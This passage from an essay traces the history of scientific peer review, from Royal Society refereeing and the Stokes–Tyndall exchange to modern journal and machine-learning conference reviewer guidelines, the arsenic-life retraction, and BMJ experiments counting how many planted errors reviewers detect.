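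The surviving report doesn't show whether one of Airy's two referees wanted to correct his errors and the other to explain his achievement, because it is the text they agreed on. If they did differ in this way, the present argument is as old as written refereeing. Referees in these years were unsure about their job. Some thought they should criticise a paper and suggest changes, while others thought they only had to say whether the society should print it. Two referees writing a joint report could therefore disagree about its purpose as well as about the paper.

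Out of politeness, the society also published a report only when the referees could praise the paper warmly, so two people might spend days on a mediocre paper and never see their report published. Within about a year of formally announcing the new system, the society stopped requiring joint reports and stopped publishing them. Referees still wrote reports to help the committee decide, but they wrote separately and in confidence, so readers could no longer find out what a referee had looked at. Vazire's proposal that journals publish referees' reports would restore part of what the society gave up in the 1830s.

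### What the first referees looked for

Fyfe and colleagues have gone through the two surviving volumes of reports from 1830 to 1848. The volumes contain almost 300 reports on about 230 papers, and fifteen men wrote half of the reports. Some reports are a single paragraph long and others fill eight sides of letter paper.

The referees had no formal criteria. When they liked a paper, they usually called it valuable, important or worthy. When they didn't, they often complained that it contained nothing new or was too long. Peter Mark Roget, who later compiled the thesaurus, objected to the style, vocabulary and spelling of an 1848 paper on the muscles between the ribs.

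Fyfe and colleagues say that referees also tried to spot errors in logic or mathematics. In 1842 the Oxford mathematician Baden Powell thought well of a paper's general character, but the Edinburgh physicist James David Forbes considered some of its arguments faulty. Powell deferred to him because Forbes knew more about the details.

A referee could work through a proof at a desk, but one who doubted an observation could do little except say so and advise against publication. Michael Faraday, who discovered how to generate electricity with a magnet, wrote while refereeing a paper in 1831 that he would have to make experiments before he felt satisfied, and added, "This I have not time to do nor should it be expected." The anatomist Richard Owen once examined most of the specimens an author had described to make sure the descriptions were accurate, but this was unusual.

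Faraday's excuse is very close to the one reviewers give today, and it covers the same kinds of flaw. It would excuse a referee for missing the swapped age labels in the tablet trial, but not for missing the wrong denominator. But Faraday did expect that "the paper ought to tell the story clearly", so an unclear account was a reason for doubt even when nobody could say what had gone wrong in the laboratory.

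Refereeing was still far from universal, even at the Royal Society. The Society printed 386 papers in full in the *Transactions* between 1832 and 1848. Reports survive on only about 230 papers, and barely half of the reports that made a clear recommendation favoured printing. Some reports have probably been lost, but Fyfe and colleagues think the gap is large enough to show that papers could still be printed without a report. Well-known authors such as Owen got their papers accepted easily. The secretaries mainly needed referees when they were unsure about a paper.

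### Letting the author keep a doubtful conclusion

A case from 1861 shows what a referee might do after finding something he thought was wrong. John Tyndall, a physicist at the Royal Institution in London, had measured how well different gases trap heat, work that helped explain the greenhouse effect. In his paper he also suggested that good conductors of heat are generally bad radiators of it. One of the referees was George Gabriel Stokes, the society's secretary for the physical sciences.

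Physics Today's *What it was like to be peer reviewed in the 1860s* (2017) describes the review of Tyndall's paper. Stokes told the committee that he disagreed with Tyndall about conduction and radiation, but he recommended the paper anyway because Tyndall "had done such good work" that he had a right to keep the conclusion if he wanted to. The committee ordered the paper printed.

Stokes wrote to Tyndall only after that, listing five places where Tyndall should clarify or reconsider his argument. One concern was that heat could escape into the rock salt in the apparatus. Another was the claim about conductors, which Stokes did not think was necessarily a physical law. The two exchanged several more letters, and Tyndall changed the paper in response to all five points. The printed version presented the relation between conduction and radiation as a question for further experiments.

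By the checking standard, this was excellent refereeing. Stokes found a weak inference and a possible source of experimental error, and Tyndall dealt with both. But the committee's decision didn't depend on this. Tyndall could have ignored the letter and published his original conclusion, and under the society's notice at the front of the volume, he would have been responsible for it. The arrangement also relied on Stokes, who had known Tyndall for years and was willing to do the work. An author the secretary didn't know, or whose subject he didn't understand, might get much less help.

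In 1845 the Royal Society's referees rejected a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases. The paper stayed in the society's archive until 1892, when Lord Rayleigh arranged for the society to print it. Rayleigh thought a learned society naturally hesitated to publish work of uncertain value, and he advised unknown authors with speculative ideas to publish elsewhere.

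### Pages, pictures and short answers

The society's treasurer, John Evans, warned the Council in 1894 about the soaring cost of printing, and the society sent referees a new letter of guidance. A paper for the *Transactions* was supposed to mark "a distinct step in the advancement of Natural Knowledge". In the letter, the society also asked whether it could print the paper in a shorter form, whether the author could leave out any parts that were unnecessary or might give offence, and whether fewer illustrations would do. From 1907 it also told referees the estimated cost of each paper.

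Referees could still report mistakes. The letter asked them to keep their advice to the committee separate from any detailed criticisms meant for the author, which suggests the society expected some referees to write such criticisms. But referees also had to consider the length of the manuscript and the printer's estimate, as well as whether the results were right.

Elsewhere people were starting to want more from referees. As the number of journals grew, scientists complained that much of the work being published was bad. The physiologist Michael Foster called it sewage thrown into the pure stream of science. Baldwin describes how some people came to see the referee, once an adviser who helped a journal avoid embarrassment, as a gatekeeper who protected the scientific literature as a whole. Something like the checking view first had wide support at this point, about sixty years after written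 refereeing began.

The Royal Society introduced a printed sheet for referees in 1898, and by the 1950s it was asking them standard questions, such as whether a paper contained contributions "of sufficient scientific interest". Marginal Revolution's *The early history of peer review*, which reproduces part of a *Nature* article by the journalist David Adam, describes the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin's report on Francis Crick and James Watson's full paper on the structure of DNA. The report was barely 50 words long. Apart from answering yes or no, Hodgkin commented only that Crick and Watson should touch up their photographs to remove the reflections of chairs in a perspex rod.

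Hodgkin may have checked the paper carefully despite writing such a short report. She was an expert on molecular structures, and the report does not show how long she spent on the paper. Crick and Watson had also already announced the discovery in *Nature*, so other experts had had a chance to object. But the report does show that the society could accept one of the most important papers of the century without asking its referee to explain why she believed it. In 1877, by contrast, the physicist Robert Clifton had sent in 24 pages on two optics papers and apologised for the length. Ferlier told Adam that the standard questions greatly reduced the time and effort that referees put in.

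### Einstein's anonymous expert

In 1936 Albert Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent the American journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. Six weeks later the editor, John Tate, sent Einstein a critical report from an anonymous referee and asked for a response. Einstein replied that he had not authorised Tate to show the manuscript to specialists before printing it. He saw no reason to address the comments, which he called erroneous in any case, and withdrew the paper. He never submitted another research article to the journal.

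Einstein's surprise was reasonable. Physics Today points out that *Physical Review* had not sent his previous paper there to a referee, although it made provocative claims about quantum mechanics. In Germany, where Einstein had built his career, eminent editors such as Max Planck usually decided for themselves what to publish. *Physical Review* was also fairly casual about refereeing. Howard Robertson, one of its regular referees, once suggested that an author could improve a paper by writing it in invisible ink.

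But Einstein was wrong about the waves, which physicists detected in 2015, and he and Rosen later published a revised version of the paper elsewhere. A journal that trusted Einstein's reputation would have printed the false claim. A referee's objections delayed the paper, at a time when few people thought refereeing guaranteed anything.

Most physicists already believed in gravitational waves, so a referee could have rightly doubted the paper's conclusion because it was implausible, without finding the mistake that led to it. Even so, Tate expected Einstein to answer the report's criticisms, as an editor would today, rather than treating it as just an opinion on whether the paper was interesting. By the 1930s at least some editors were using referees to challenge the substance of a paper, whatever the founders of refereeing had intended.

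### How far one archive can settle the question

Historians who studied the Royal Society's archive conclude that between 1665 and 1965 its committees and referees considered only intermittently whether research was reliable. They were usually more interested in protecting the society's reputation, saving it money or deciding which authors deserved the honour of a long paper. This is good evidence that peer review was not created to guarantee correctness.

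The evidence gives less support to the stronger claim that looking for errors was never part of a referee's job. Forbes and Stokes both looked for them without apologising for it. A society that set up refereeing to protect its reputation could still want referees to point out bad reasoning, since publishing it could damage that reputation.

The written record may also be misleading about how much checking went on. Before 1832 most advisers spoke to the committee instead of writing to it. A referee who worked through ten pages of algebra and found nothing wrong might have just called the paper valuable, as might one who had skipped the algebra. But a volume of reports can also make checking seem more common than it was, because the papers sent to referees were often ones somebody already doubted.

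The Royal Society may not have been typical. It could afford to print long papers and could ask several hundred fellows for free advice. Many important journals had no referees. *Nature* and the *Philosophical Magazine* had to come out on schedule, and their editors were usually short of good papers, so they had little reason to wait for an outside opinion. Baldwin says nobody thought less of such journals for it. The French Académie also decided against refereeing for the weekly journal it founded in 1835, because it wanted to publish quickly.

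A critic who replied to Baldwin in Physics Today thought historians should look beyond the British Isles before calling Whewell the inventor of peer review. The critic describes a French committee that asked an author to add the citations a referee had mentioned, and says that Planck preferred suggesting improvements to rejecting his colleagues' papers. Neither example involves checking results, but the Paris commissions that investigated discoveries in the eighteenth century did check them. Verification would look much more like an original purpose of review if historians started with those commissions.

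A summary of three centuries can't show what people expected in the last few decades of the period, when expectations were changing fast. The society dropped its old notice in 1957. That same year, its assistant secretary told an audience of librarians that high-class refereeing maintained the quality of the science that learned societies published. The timing may be a coincidence, but a librarian who believed him would have had no reason to think that the facts still rested on the authors' word alone.

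### From advice to a mark of legitimacy

After the Second World War, many journals turned to outside referees because their editors had too much to read. The editorial board of *Science* refereed papers itself until the 1950s, when its members complained that assessing hundreds of technical papers was neither pleasant nor a good use of their time. Alexander Gutman, who edited the *American Journal of Medicine*, wanted to make nearly all the decisions himself so that authors would not have to wait, but by the 1960s he could no longer keep up.

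Workload explains why editors asked for help, but not why scientists came to think that research without peer review was hardly science. Baldwin attributes that change to an argument about public money in the United States. By 1953, government spending on science had risen to 25 times its prewar level. In the 1970s, when the economy was in trouble, some members of Congress wanted to know what taxpayers were getting for the money.

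The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, was an easy target. Senator William Proxmire gave it the first two of his monthly Golden Fleece Awards for wasting public money, one for a study of why people fall in love and one for research into why humans, rats and monkeys clench their jaws under stress. John Conlan, a congressman from Arizona, objected to a school social science course that the NSF had paid for, and demanded the referees' full reports and names. The NSF's director, Guyford Stever, refused, saying that the referees had expected their reports to stay confidential.

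In July 1975 a House subcommittee held six days of hearings on peer review at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Conlan argued that NSF staff could ignore the referees and fund whatever they liked. The NSF kept the referees' names secret, but agreed to send applicants the full reports and set up an office to make sure staff gave referees' opinions proper weight. Almost every witness defended review by fellow scientists, and one called it "an indispensable component" of deciding who should get funds.

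Baldwin (2018) describes scientists who were under pressure to account for research money but wanted to keep their influence over who received it. Peer review let them say that researchers were being held to account, and that only other scientists could do this. It also gave referees more power, since ignoring them now looked like an abuse.

Grant review had little to do with catching errors in papers. A proposal describes research that nobody has done yet, so a referee can criticise the plan but has no results to check. The name "peer review" also came from outside publishing. Americans first used it for doctors assessing one another's work and for committees assessing grant applications. In 1973 the physician Irvine Page listed what the phrase meant to different people, and refereeing for journals was not on the list. Journals adopted the name during the 1970s and gained some of the authority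 that scientists had claimed for review in front of Congress.

The hearings cannot be the whole explanation, because in Britain David Davies had made refereeing standard at *Nature* two years earlier, when he became its editor in 1973. He was trying to protect the journal from accusations of cronyism and elitism. An editor who follows an outside referee's advice can point to the report if accused of favouring friends. The Royal Society had a similar reason in 1752, when its Council used a secret ballot to conceal its members' judgments after Hill had made fun of them.

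In 1989, during the excitement about cold fusion, Davies's successor at *Nature*, John Maddox, insisted that peer review was an essential way of scrutinising research before anyone announced it. But that same year, the editors of *The Lancet* objected that Americans expected far too much of peer review. At their journal, they said, reviewers were "advisers not decision makers".

The editors of *The Lancet* were defending an older idea of refereeing, one a Royal Society secretary of the 1850s would have shared, but their authors increasingly expected the newer one. American scientists, who were too numerous for a leading medical journal to ignore, had come to regard journals without systematic review as unreliable. According to Baldwin, the editors began using more and more referees because they feared losing American authors and readers. By the 1990s, few journals anywhere operated without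 referees.

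## What journals and conferences ask of reviewers today

In the 1890s the Royal Society wrote to its referees to ask, among other things, whether a paper could be shorter. Reviewers now usually fill in a form, and many journals and conferences publish their forms and guidelines online, so anyone can check whether editors ask reviewers to look for errors. Editors commonly ask whether the work is sound, but they are much vaguer about what a reviewer has to do before answering.

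### An expert opinion on validity

The selection view ought to fit *PLOS ONE* badly, because this general science journal does not select papers for their importance. According to its *Guidelines for Reviewers*, the journal uses peer review to decide whether a paper is "technically rigorous" and meets the scientific and ethical standard for publication. The statistics must meet a high technical standard, and the data must support the conclusions.

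The journal asks reviewers to give its editors "an expert opinion regarding the validity and quality of the manuscript", which they can do without verifying anything. The guidelines should still lead reviewers of the blood-pressure tablet paper to object to its design, but they do not tell reviewers to recalculate the percentages.

*PLOS ONE* also asks reviewers whether the authors have deposited their original data, whether any software they wrote is freely available, and whether someone could repeat the experiments from the description. These questions are about access, so a reviewer could truthfully answer yes to all of them without opening a file, leaving the swapped age labels in the script. The journal hopes to have the review within ten days, which leaves little time to work through someone else's analysis.

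In a guide to its article types, PLOS ONE promises to invite a statistical reviewer for every manuscript that reports clinical trial results. A statistician would have a good chance of noticing an error such as a wrong denominator. The journal seems to accept that ordinary reviewers can't always do this kind of checking.

The publisher Springer expects a bit more of ordinary reviewers. *Statistics*, part of its peer review guidance, tells them to "carefully examine the statistical methods and reporting" and to let the editor know if they don't feel qualified. This is closer to verification, because a reviewer can only find a percentage that contradicts a table by comparing the two.

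More selective journals also want reviewers to judge importance. PLOS Biology's *Reviewer Guidelines* require research to be scientifically valid and exceptional in originality, importance to the field and interest to other scientists. Even *PLOS ONE*, which tells people assessing a paper not to consider novelty, asks reviewers how significant the paper's main claims are for the discipline.

### What editors request and what reviewers think matters

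In *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* (2015), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues compared what editors ask of people reviewing reports of medical trials with what reviewers themselves consider important. They collected possible tasks from earlier research and the instructions of 171 journals, then had 203 people who had each reviewed at least one trial sort the tasks by importance.

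The participants gave the highest rating to evaluating the risk of bias, which means asking whether the way researchers ran a trial could have distorted its result. The doctors' choice of patients in the tablet trial is a typical example of such a risk. Only 5 per cent of editors clearly requested this task. Editors most often requested a recommendation about publication, a task that just 21 per cent of the participants placed in the top third.

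These figures support the selection view, since editors seem mostly to have wanted help with a decision. But the 5 per cent covers only clear requests, and a journal that asks whether the methods are appropriate presumably expects reviewers to think about bias, even if it never uses the word. The instructions are also more than ten years old.

*A scoping review on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers* (Glonti, Cauchi and colleagues, 2019) identified 73 different reviewer tasks in more than 200 articles and other documents about reviewing for biomedical journals. Nobody could do all 73 properly in ten days, so unless an editor sets priorities, reviewers have to choose for themselves. One may spend an evening on the statistics and another on the literature review, and both can feel they have done the job.

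Expectations of peer review have grown too. Horbach and Halffman, who traced the history of different forms of review, describe the hope that it will detect fraud as fairly recent. Professional bodies encourage high expectations in broader terms. The Society for Neuroscience tells its members in *2. Reviewers of Manuscripts* that peer review helps to ensure that research is "well designed and executed" and promotes data that are "properly analyzed". A doctor or journalist who read this would probably imagine something more thorough than an opinion formed in ten days. Most of the London doctors who answered Patel and colleagues' survey already expected something like this.

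### Proofs that reviewers may leave unread

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers roughly as journals do. Some of these papers consist mainly of mathematical proofs. Reviewers can't cite missing data as a reason for not checking a proof, because a complete proof contains all the evidence for its theorem.

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest of these conferences, tells reviewers of theory papers that "the primary criterion is the correctness of the claims". It does not require them to verify every line, but it asks them to check the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results.

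Another rule makes the request easier to avoid. NeurIPS authors have nine pages for their main text and can put proofs in an appendix. The *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* left everything beyond the nine pages to the reviewer's discretion, and NeurIPS still tells reviewers in its 2026 handbook that they needn't read supplementary material. A reviewer who skipped the proof of the main theorem could hardly be very confident in it, but might not have broken any rule about what to read.

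NeurIPS also asks reviewers to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer who chooses 5 states that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully. Those who choose 1, 2 or 3 state that they did not, but they can still recommend acceptance. The organisers tell area chairs, who do roughly the job of an editor, to judge the review itself rather than the confidence score, which may be "more a measure of personality".

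ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used to ask about checking more directly. It asked reviewers on its 2025 form whether they had checked any proofs for correctness and, if so, which ones (ICML, 2025). It asked similar questions about the experiments and the supplementary material. Reviewers could answer no, but the area chair would then know that they hadn't checked.

ICML (2026) dropped those questions. Reviewers now consider, among other things, whether the proofs are correct, and rate the paper's soundness from 1 to 4. This is more demanding in one way, because reviewers have to judge the proofs, but they don't have to explain how they reached their judgment beyond choosing a number on the same confidence scale that NeurIPS uses. In both years the organisers told reviewers to assess correctness carefully and warned that checking whether a paper supports its claims often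 takes longer than any other part of reviewing.

Reviewers for both conferences end by giving the paper an overall score from 1 to 6. The score reflects the paper as a whole, but correctness is supposed to count for more than other qualities. NeurIPS lists technical flaws as a reason to give a 2, which means reject, and describes papers that deserve a 3, 4 or 5 as technically solid. If a reviewer finds a serious mistake, the paper should therefore be rejected, however exciting it is.

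Reviewers are less likely to find mistakes in code. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload their code to help reviewers assess the work, but it does not require reviewers to run it. It warns reviewers that nobody has vetted the code for security and recommends running it in an isolated environment. The risk and extra setup give unpaid reviewers with several papers to read another reason not to run the code.

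NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of every paper they accept, much as Vazire wants journals to do, whereas *PLOS ONE* lets authors decide whether to publish the reviews. If none of the reviews mentions the main proof, a careful reader might decide to check it.

### Science retracts the arsenic paper

How a journal handles an error after publication is also evidence of what it takes responsibility for. In December 2010 *Science* published a paper online by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and eleven colleagues about a bacterium from Mono Lake in California. They claimed that the bacterium could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element found in all known life, and build arsenic into its DNA. NASA, which employed some of the researchers, announced the finding at a press conference.

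Critics objected almost immediately that arsenic cannot form the stable chemical bonds that DNA needs, and that the bacteria were probably living on traces of phosphate that had contaminated the arsenic compound. When the paper appeared in print six months later, *Science* published eight critical comments with it. Two attempts to replicate the findings failed in 2012. *Science* did not retract the paper until 24 July 2025.

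Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) quotes the retraction notice, in which Holden Thorp, the journal's editor in chief, wrote that there had been no deliberate fraud or misconduct. He explained that in 2012 the journal retracted papers only when the editor needed to warn readers about manipulated data or the authors had problems to report. It now also considers retraction appropriate if a paper's experiments "do not support its key conclusions".

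Thorp did not mention contamination in the notice, but he and Valda Vinson, the executive editor, discussed it in a blog post the same day. They pointed to an old criticism that the researchers had not purified the DNA enough before testing it for arsenic, and concluded that the key claim rested on flawed data. Thorp told Retraction Watch that their explanation was more detailed than what the journal would usually put in a retraction notice.

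This fits poorly with Thorp's complaint two years earlier, in *We’re retracting two papers from Stanford’s outgoing president* (2023), that journals were "often timid about explaining the details of errors" for fear of damaging public trust.

*Science finally retracts the 2010 arsenic life paper* (2025), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reproduces a letter opposing the retraction, signed by ten of the arsenic life paper's twelve authors. They argued that disputes about how well evidence supports a conclusion are a normal part of science. They also accused *Science* of going beyond the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, because the retraction notice alleged no misconduct or error.

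The authors had a reasonable complaint about the notice. One of them, Ariel Anbar, told Retraction Watch that no draft they saw had mentioned contamination, and that they received the blog post only when a reporter sent it to them. He also says they answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the failed replications did not faithfully reproduce their conditions.

The COPE guidelines allow retraction for mistakes as well as misconduct. In *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good* (2025), the biologist David Sanders quotes a passage that covers findings made unreliable by "honest error, naïve mistakes, or research misconduct". Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the "arsenic life" paper came out, asked why its authors had not spent the intervening years doing the obvious experiments to answer their critics.

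### Does a journal now answer for correctness?

By the selection standard, the arsenic paper was a success. It was on an important subject, other researchers cited it more than 300 times, and its authors say it stimulated productive research. Thorp and Vinson instead wrote that the journal's peer review and editorial decisions had "led to the publication of a paper with seriously flawed content", and they accepted responsibility for the journal's part. The Royal Society had refused any such responsibility in its 1752 notice, which left authors responsible for their own facts and reasoning.

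People on both sides of the dispute over the retraction blamed the reviewers. Why Evolution Is True includes the view that journals should retract papers only for fraud or misconduct, and that the main culprits were the reviewers who let shoddy data into the literature. Sanders, who supported the retraction, says a 2013 *USA Today* investigation showed that the reviewers were largely unqualified. He had campaigned against the paper for years, so he is not a neutral judge of them. But his more specific point, that a supplementary table in the paper contained data showing the phosphate problem, does not depend on the reviewers' qualifications.

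If so, a reviewer who read the supplement could have seen the error without visiting the laboratory. A reviewer could also have doubted the conclusion because the chemistry was so implausible. Sanders thinks the editors found it hard to reject the senior authors' assurances, which may also help explain why the judgment of plausibility failed.

But *Science* accepts responsibility only within limits. Thorp told Retraction Watch that the journal had no plans to re-examine other papers that had attracted technical comments. Before acting on a complaint, he wants a serious, detailed technical challenge and evidence that the editors can examine without the cooperation of the authors or their institution. In this case, the failed replications provided that evidence. Even then, the journal began moving toward a retraction only after a *New York Times* reporter working on a story about Wolfe-Simon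 contacted it.

So *Science* will now sometimes withdraw a claim because it is wrong, but the journal relies on other people to show the error. This practice is not a promise to readers that someone checked the claim before publication.

The arsenic case is not unique. Retraction Watch counts 20 papers that *Science* has retracted since 2019, many of them for errors that weren't necessarily misconduct, although a commenter on the article disputes that description. Retraction Watch also reported on a *Science* paper about drought and forests whose authors withdrew it after calculation errors were discovered.

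The arsenic authors also defended themselves by citing peer review, writing in their letter that their data "were peer-reviewed, openly debated in the literature, and stimulated productive research". Sanders thinks they mistook publication for a demonstration that the work was valid. It is hard to blame journalists and doctors for using the label this way if experienced scientists can do so too.

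### Which errors reviewers have to look for

Editors can say they never asked reviewers to check for certain kinds of error, but they can't say this about flaws in design or reasoning. *PLOS ONE*, NeurIPS and ICML all ask reviewers whether the methods are appropriate or the evidence supports the claims. Chauvin and colleagues' results suggest that medical editors could ask about such flaws much more clearly.

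The defence that peer review was never meant to catch errors is weakest for mathematical proofs, at least at NeurIPS and ICML. Reviewers there have to judge whether the central results are correct, although the rules on supplementary material give them some room to skip checking the proofs.

It is less clear whether reviewers are expected to catch simple numerical errors. Springer and the Korean nursing journal ask reviewers to look closely at the statistics. *PLOS ONE* sends trials to a statistician, but its general guidelines ask only for an opinion on whether the analysis meets a high standard. A reviewer who missed the wrong denominator could say that nobody had told them to redo the division, though an editor could reply that nobody should need to be told to check a sum on which the paper's main claim depends.

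The defence that peer review was never meant to catch errors is mostly true for errors hidden in data or code. *PLOS ONE* asks reviewers whether the files are available, and NeurIPS lets them run the code, but neither requires them to look for a swapped label. The conferences leave much of the checking to authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids fabricated data and requires authors who discover a significant error before the final version to tell the organisers promptly, then correct or retract the paper. Under that rule, the team might correct the swapped labels if someone reopened the script in time, but the rule would not stop the research assistant who invented the readings.

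## How many planted errors reviewers find, and when that counts as failure

In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers at two medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to test how many flaws in design and reasoning the journals' reviewers would report. In the *BMJ*'s experiments, reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the main errors on average.

### Eight weaknesses in an accepted paper

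Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) mainly wanted to know whether anonymity affects the quality of reviews. They took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed, added eight weaknesses to its methods, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers.

The researchers divided the reviewers at random into five groups. Two groups did not know who had written the paper, and some groups had to sign their reports. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know it was part of a study.

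Only 221 reviewers sent back a report, and they commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, and chance could easily explain the differences. Neither hiding the authors' names nor making reviewers sign their reports helped them find errors. Knowing about the study doesn't seem to have made much difference either.

Richard Smith's story of the 300 reviewers seems to be about the same experiment. In *The peer review drugs don't work*, published in Times Higher Education, he adds that a fifth of them found no errors. His 300 matches neither the 420 who received the paper nor the 221 who answered, so he may have been working from memory. He also says the paper was 600 words long. If so, it had an error about every 75 words, and reviewers are unlikely to have missed errors because they got tired partway through.

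Christopher Martyn, one of the three researchers, later wrote about the experience in *Peer review: some questions from Socrates*, an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. The editor admits that a few reviewers felt tricked and wrote angry letters. Socrates is more interested in whether the journal should blame itself for giving a difficult job to people with no training, and whether reviewers know what editors expect when they request a report.

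The same question applies to the experiment. The reviewers, at least those who received the paper in the usual way, had agreed only to write an ordinary review. The researchers then scored these reviews by how many of eight particular weaknesses they mentioned. A reviewer who noticed a weakness but thought it too minor to mention got no credit for it.

### An invented study

In 1998, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* went further and made up a whole study for an experiment by William Baxt and colleagues. According to KevinMD (2013), a website for doctors, the journal filled the fictitious manuscript with major and minor errors and sent it to 203 reviewers. KevinMD uses the experiment to argue that doctors don't automatically write careful reviews when they get the chance.

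An invented study has a practical advantage over a real one with errors added, because reviewers can't look up the original and won't have heard it presented at a conference.

A fictitious manuscript can also show whether editors know which of their reviewers are observant. Callaham, an emergency physician at the University of California, San Francisco, compared editors' ratings of reviewers with the number of flaws those reviewers reported in such a manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones, so the editors' ratings were at least partly accurate.

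How many flaws a reviewer found had little to do with two other possible signs of a good reviewer: how often they recommended accepting papers and how often their advice matched the final decision. An editor therefore can't find observant reviewers by looking for strict ones.

### Nine major errors in each of three papers

The *BMJ* later ran a much larger experiment to test whether training makes reviewers better (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). The experiment also produced the most detailed figures on what reviewers miss.

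The researchers chose three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way to organise or manage clinical work. They picked subjects such as medical records because these concern doctors in every specialty. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Reviewers had three weeks to review each paper and received the *BMJ*'s standard guidance. They knew the papers were part of a study, and the journal did not pay them.

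Two people then counted the major errors that each report identified, without knowing who had written it or whether the reviewer had been trained. Their counts agreed closely, so the results do not depend much on one person's judgment of what counts as spotting an error.

Schroter, Black and colleagues analysed data from 607 reviewers in a later article on the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

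In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. Randomisation is biased when something other than chance influences who gets which treatment, as the doctors' choice of patients did in the tablet trial.

Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed out the biased randomisation, the error that reviewers found most easily. For every paper, below 40 per cent of the reviewers who did not reject it pointed out this error. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, especially those concerning the context of a study.

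The experiment was artificial in ways that could have pushed the results up or down. Reviewers might make less effort on a paper that nobody will publish, or more effort because someone is watching. Schroter and colleagues also learned that some reviewers had searched for the papers and found the published originals. Some assumed that the papers were therefore good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and looked harder.

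The people who took part may also have been better than average. Fewer than half of the 1,256 reviewers the researchers considered were eligible and agreed to participate. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. The averages for the second and third papers therefore leave out some of the weaker reviewers.

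### What training changed

After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what *BMJ* editors want from a review and how to assess a randomised trial. Another group received similar material by post to study alone, and a third got no training. The researchers sent out the second paper two or three months later and the third about six months after that.

On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, the workshop group found 2.96, and the group that studied alone found 3.14. The best group found about one more error than the untrained reviewers and still missed almost six. The gap was smaller on the third paper, where untrained reviewers found 2.71 errors and the two trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18. After Schroter and colleagues allowed for how well each group did at the start, that difference could have been due to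 chance.

About four in five people in each trained group thought their reviews would improve. Editors who scored the reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing about the training gave an average of 2.85 to reviews by people who had studied alone and 2.56 to reviews by people with no training. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference smaller than 0.4 would not matter to an editor, and this one was 0.29.

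Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten randomised trials, concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer review. For error detection it relies on a single trial of 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones found 2.7. These figures closely match the results for the *BMJ*'s third paper and probably come from it, in which case they don't independently confirm the benefit. Cochrane rates the evidence as low-certainty.

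Reminding reviewers worked no better than giving them lessons. In two of the trials that Cochrane examined, researchers emailed reviewers reminders to check papers against a reporting checklist, which lists what a paper should disclose about its methods. The published papers were hardly any more complete as a result.

A day may be too short. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with experienced ones, who discussed their first three reviews with them by email or phone. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled trials of mentoring, feedback and other training, found no effect on the quality of reports, although the results varied a lot between trials.

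Schroter and colleagues thought that something between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study might work better. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course* describes a course of about this length for doctoral students in Berlin. It lasts around 18 weeks and includes 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops in which students review real manuscripts with a mentor. Its designers judge it mainly by editors' ratings of the students' reviews, but a better rating doesn't necessarily mean a student finds more errors.

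Even the value of long training is uncertain. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviews. But a 2007 study of 2,856 reviews by 308 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, described on KevinMD, found that neither such training nor experience nor academic rank significantly predicted who would write better reviews, though younger reviewers generally did better.

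Reviewers may miss errors more from lack of time than from lack of knowledge. Those in the *BMJ* trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, and according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, trained reviewers spent only about eight minutes longer than untrained ones. Learning about more kinds of error may not help reviewers find many more if they don't spend much more time looking.

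### The reviewer who stopped at three

In a letter, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, described calling a *BMJ* test paper unpublishable. She had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never took up the offer. The paper was probably from the 1998 trial, because it contained eight errors and Greenhalgh did not know about the experiment.

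In the letter *Peer review not yet sunk*, Greenhalgh guesses that many of the other reviewers did much the same and then moved on to other things. If so, a low count of planted errors might come from a competent reviewer who had already told the editor enough to make a decision.

Greenhalgh also objected more broadly that the *BMJ*'s staff saw reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors, when it is really a scholarly task of interpretation and judgment. On this view, an experiment that only counts errors will make reviewers look bad at a job they were not trying to do.

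Smith replied in Times Higher Education that the *BMJ*'s editors mostly discussed interpretation when they discussed papers, and that some of the planted errors concerned interpretation too. His reply answers the charge that the test was purely technical, but not the point about stopping, because a reviewer who stops listing errors after seeing enough will leave out errors of interpretation too.

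Schroter and colleagues acknowledged the same problem in their own trial. They wrote that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

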